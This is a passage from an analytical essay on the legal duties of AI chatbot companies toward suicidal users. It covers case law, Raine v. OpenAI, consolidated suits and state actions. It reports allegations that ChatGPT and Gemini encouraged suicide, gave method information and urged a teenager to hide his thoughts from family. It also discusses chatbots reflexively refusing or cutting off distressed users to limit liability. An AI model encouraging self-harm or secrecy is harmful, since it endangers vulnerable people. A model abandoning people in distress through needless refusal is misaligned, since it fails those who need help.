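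American courts make an exception for special relationships, such as a hospital's with its patients. Two cases show how far that exception extends when someone is suicidal. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, and that knowing about a danger isn't enough to create a duty to prevent it. In *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a university that actually knows a student plans to die by suicide must take reasonable measures, such as following its prevention protocol or, if the student refuses care, notifying an emergency contact. The court still ruled for the university on the facts.

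Like the pastors, a chatbot company offers conversation without a clinical licence and has no custody of the person. But it also earns money from the conversations and, like a university, can prepare for them in advance. A court that followed the Massachusetts approach would still have to decide whether a company "actually knows" something that only its software has flagged.

Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and health researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), pointed out that society lets doctors and other professionals restrict a person's liberty to keep them alive. He said chatbots have no such responsibility and mostly put the burden "right back on the person" by recommending a hotline.

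Another exception applies to people who begin to help. They must take reasonable care, and they can be liable if their carelessness increases the danger or if the other person is harmed by relying on them. This rule is close to the moral duty not to abandon someone halfway through a rescue. If the woman decided not to call anyone because a chatbot was answering her, and it then ended the conversation, her lawyers could argue that the company had begun to help and failed to take reasonable care.

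Unfortunately, this rule favours a company that never starts to help. If its chatbot refuses at the first mention of suicide, the user has nothing to rely on, so a lawyer would struggle to show that the company had undertaken to help. SB 243 removes only part of that advantage, by requiring the company to send a notice.

### What Tarasoff leaves open

Prosenjit Poddar told his doctors at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who released him, and he later killed her. Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person.

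*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 US states now impose such a duty on therapists and another 17 permit them to act. Lior asks whether AI companies should have a similar duty. She thinks confidentiality is a weaker obstacle for them than for therapists because the law gives chatbot conversations less protection.

Tarasoff concerned someone who didn't know she was in danger and couldn't protect herself without a warning. The woman at 2 a.m. described the danger herself, so warning her would achieve nothing, and warning someone else would reveal her secret. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court therefore declined to extend Tarasoff to a psychiatrist whose patient had died by suicide. It held that he had no duty to warn her parents, although a psychiatrist must still treat a suicidal patient with proper care. A court could require OpenAI to report threats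 against other people without deciding how ChatGPT should treat a suicidal user.

Lior would extend a narrow duty to self-harm. A company whose software had flagged a user might have to restrict the account, or alert the authorities or an emergency contact the user had named beforehand, much as Trusted Contact does. She recognises that false alarms would be common and that a broad duty could tempt companies to stop monitoring to avoid learning of dangers, though she expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance. Even the narrow duty might do harm, because restricting an account could take away the only place where a user has disclosed her distress.

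OpenAI told a Florida federal court that it has no duty to warn, even about violence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The case is about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC set out the current version of the case in October, in the *First Amended Complaint*.

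Some of the allegations are about active harm. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, validated his plans and urged him to hide his thoughts from his family. If this is true, OpenAI breached a negative duty, and the case doesn't depend on a duty to rescue.

Other allegations are about a failure to help. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide. They argue that OpenAI should have ended the dangerous conversations automatically and escalated them.

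The Raines also object to a change in OpenAI's written rules. Their lawyers say that ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide until May 2024, when OpenAI told it to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". They allege the company did this to keep users engaged. But the old rule, as the complaint reproduces it, covered requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and may not have applied to a user who only disclosed suicidal thoughts. The new rule also required ChatGPT to do more than keep people talking: it had to encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources.

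The amended complaint alleges intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could increase the damages, according to TIME (2025). The family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. They point out that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on a test of single requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in longer conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges. OpenAI published both the lower score and the acknowledgement after Adam's death, so the family still needs evidence of what the company knew before he died.

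The court orders that the Raines want would also affect other users. They want ChatGPT to refuse questions about methods, with no way for users to get around the refusal. They also want reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, and independent audits. In one passage they want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when a user discusses methods, but in another they want this for "self-harm content" in general. The broader order could end the woman's conversation about her suicidal thoughts, which the narrower one would let ChatGPT continue.

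The plaintiffs' lawyers also argue that ChatGPT practised psychology without a licence by using open-ended questions and "clinical empathy". If a court accepted this, a company might break the law by having its chatbot do what crisis-line volunteers do, and many companies would have their chatbots disengage from users in distress.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 response, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The referrals are relevant to whether OpenAI failed to help, but they don't bear on the claim that ChatGPT also gave him dangerous information. The count also doesn't show whether ChatGPT ever asked what was stopping him from getting help.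 California will soon collect similar counts from every company that SB 243 covers.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

Raine is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026, the San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, and a central question was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

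Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt the company from this standard. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The families reply that their claims concern design choices, such as building a chatbot to create emotional intimacy.

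Whether a failure to help counts as a legal wrong could depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A carmaker that leaves out seat belts can't defend itself by saying it had no duty to rescue passengers, because the missing belt is a defect in the car. If ChatGPT is a product, families can likewise argue that a missing alert or a weak crisis response is a design defect. If it is a service, they have to prove negligence, and OpenAI can reply that it had no duty to intervene.

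In four of the eight cases described in the request for coordination, families accuse OpenAI of violating a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A court could accept this claim without recognising a new duty to help, but it may be hard to show that a company acted "deliberately" when its software wrote the messages.

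### Other families and eight states

A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a California court in June 2026 over her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* groups her case with others that accuse ChatGPT of encouraging or aiding self-harm, an allegation of active harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says its general approach to such cases is to start with the facts and make its case respectfully.

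The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, alleges both that ChatGPT romanticised death in its conversations with his son and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, according to The San Francisco Focal. Better replies would be enough to avoid romanticising death, but to alert emergency services in Lebanon, OpenAI would need to know where a user is and whom to call there.

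A suit filed against Google in March 2026 relies more on what the company knew. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, encouraged his son to take his own life, and that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks without the company restricting it. Lior thinks such repeated warnings might support a duty to protect the user. They would make it harder for Google to argue that it couldn't have known, but the number of flags alone doesn't show how many concerned suicide or whether a person read them.

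Eight state attorneys general took a different approach in October 2026, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states' examples include both active harm, such as assisting with suicide, and failures to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

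This approach avoids the question of a duty to rescue, because a company cannot legally mislead its customers whether or not it owes them help. But a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less. If the states win, ChatGPT might come with blunter warnings but still respond to the woman as it did before.

### Does liability make chatbots hang up?

Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that lawsuits and strict laws will make chatbots worse for people in distress. They predict that a company that expects blame for any conversation later linked to a death will have its chatbot refer everyone to 988 or cut conversations off, and will invest less in detecting suicidal users. They compare this with social media, where companies under pressure restricted discussion of suicide and drove people to places with less oversight.

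Their remedy is to consider a liability shield like Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The analogy is weak because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product, not from its users. A shield that broad could protect a company even when its chatbot had given a suicidal user dangerous information.

The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* argues the opposite, that lawsuits are a powerful way to change the whole industry. The timing of OpenAI's changes gives this some support. The company introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit and added Trusted Contact the following year, though it may have planned some of this anyway.

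So far, companies have not responded to lawsuits quite as Miers and Yeh predict. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, newer chatbots pushed referrals less than their predecessors did, and most of the recent models still offered to keep talking. But the companies that make these chatbots can afford to defend themselves in court. A small company might well decide that avoiding the subject is cheaper.

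Lawyers can also search an hour-long conversation for mistakes, but if a chatbot gives a helpline number and then stops responding, they have only one reply to criticise. A legal system that punishes bad help but never abandonment therefore gives companies a reason to make their chatbots disengage, even if every verdict is fair.

A conditional safe harbour, like the one Kaveladze and colleagues propose for companies that follow agreed guidelines, could correct this better than a general shield. Legislators could limit the protection to claims that a company was wrong to let its chatbot keep talking to a user, and leave the company fully liable if the chatbot encouraged suicide or gave information about methods. They could also withhold the protection from a company whose chatbot cuts a user off just after she says she intends to act.

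Deciding what the guidelines should require is difficult because nobody has shown which replies keep people safest. If legislators fixed today's best guess in law, companies would have little reason to test anything better. Legislators could instead make the protection expire after a few years unless the company publishes how users fared under its protocol, including those who declined a referral.
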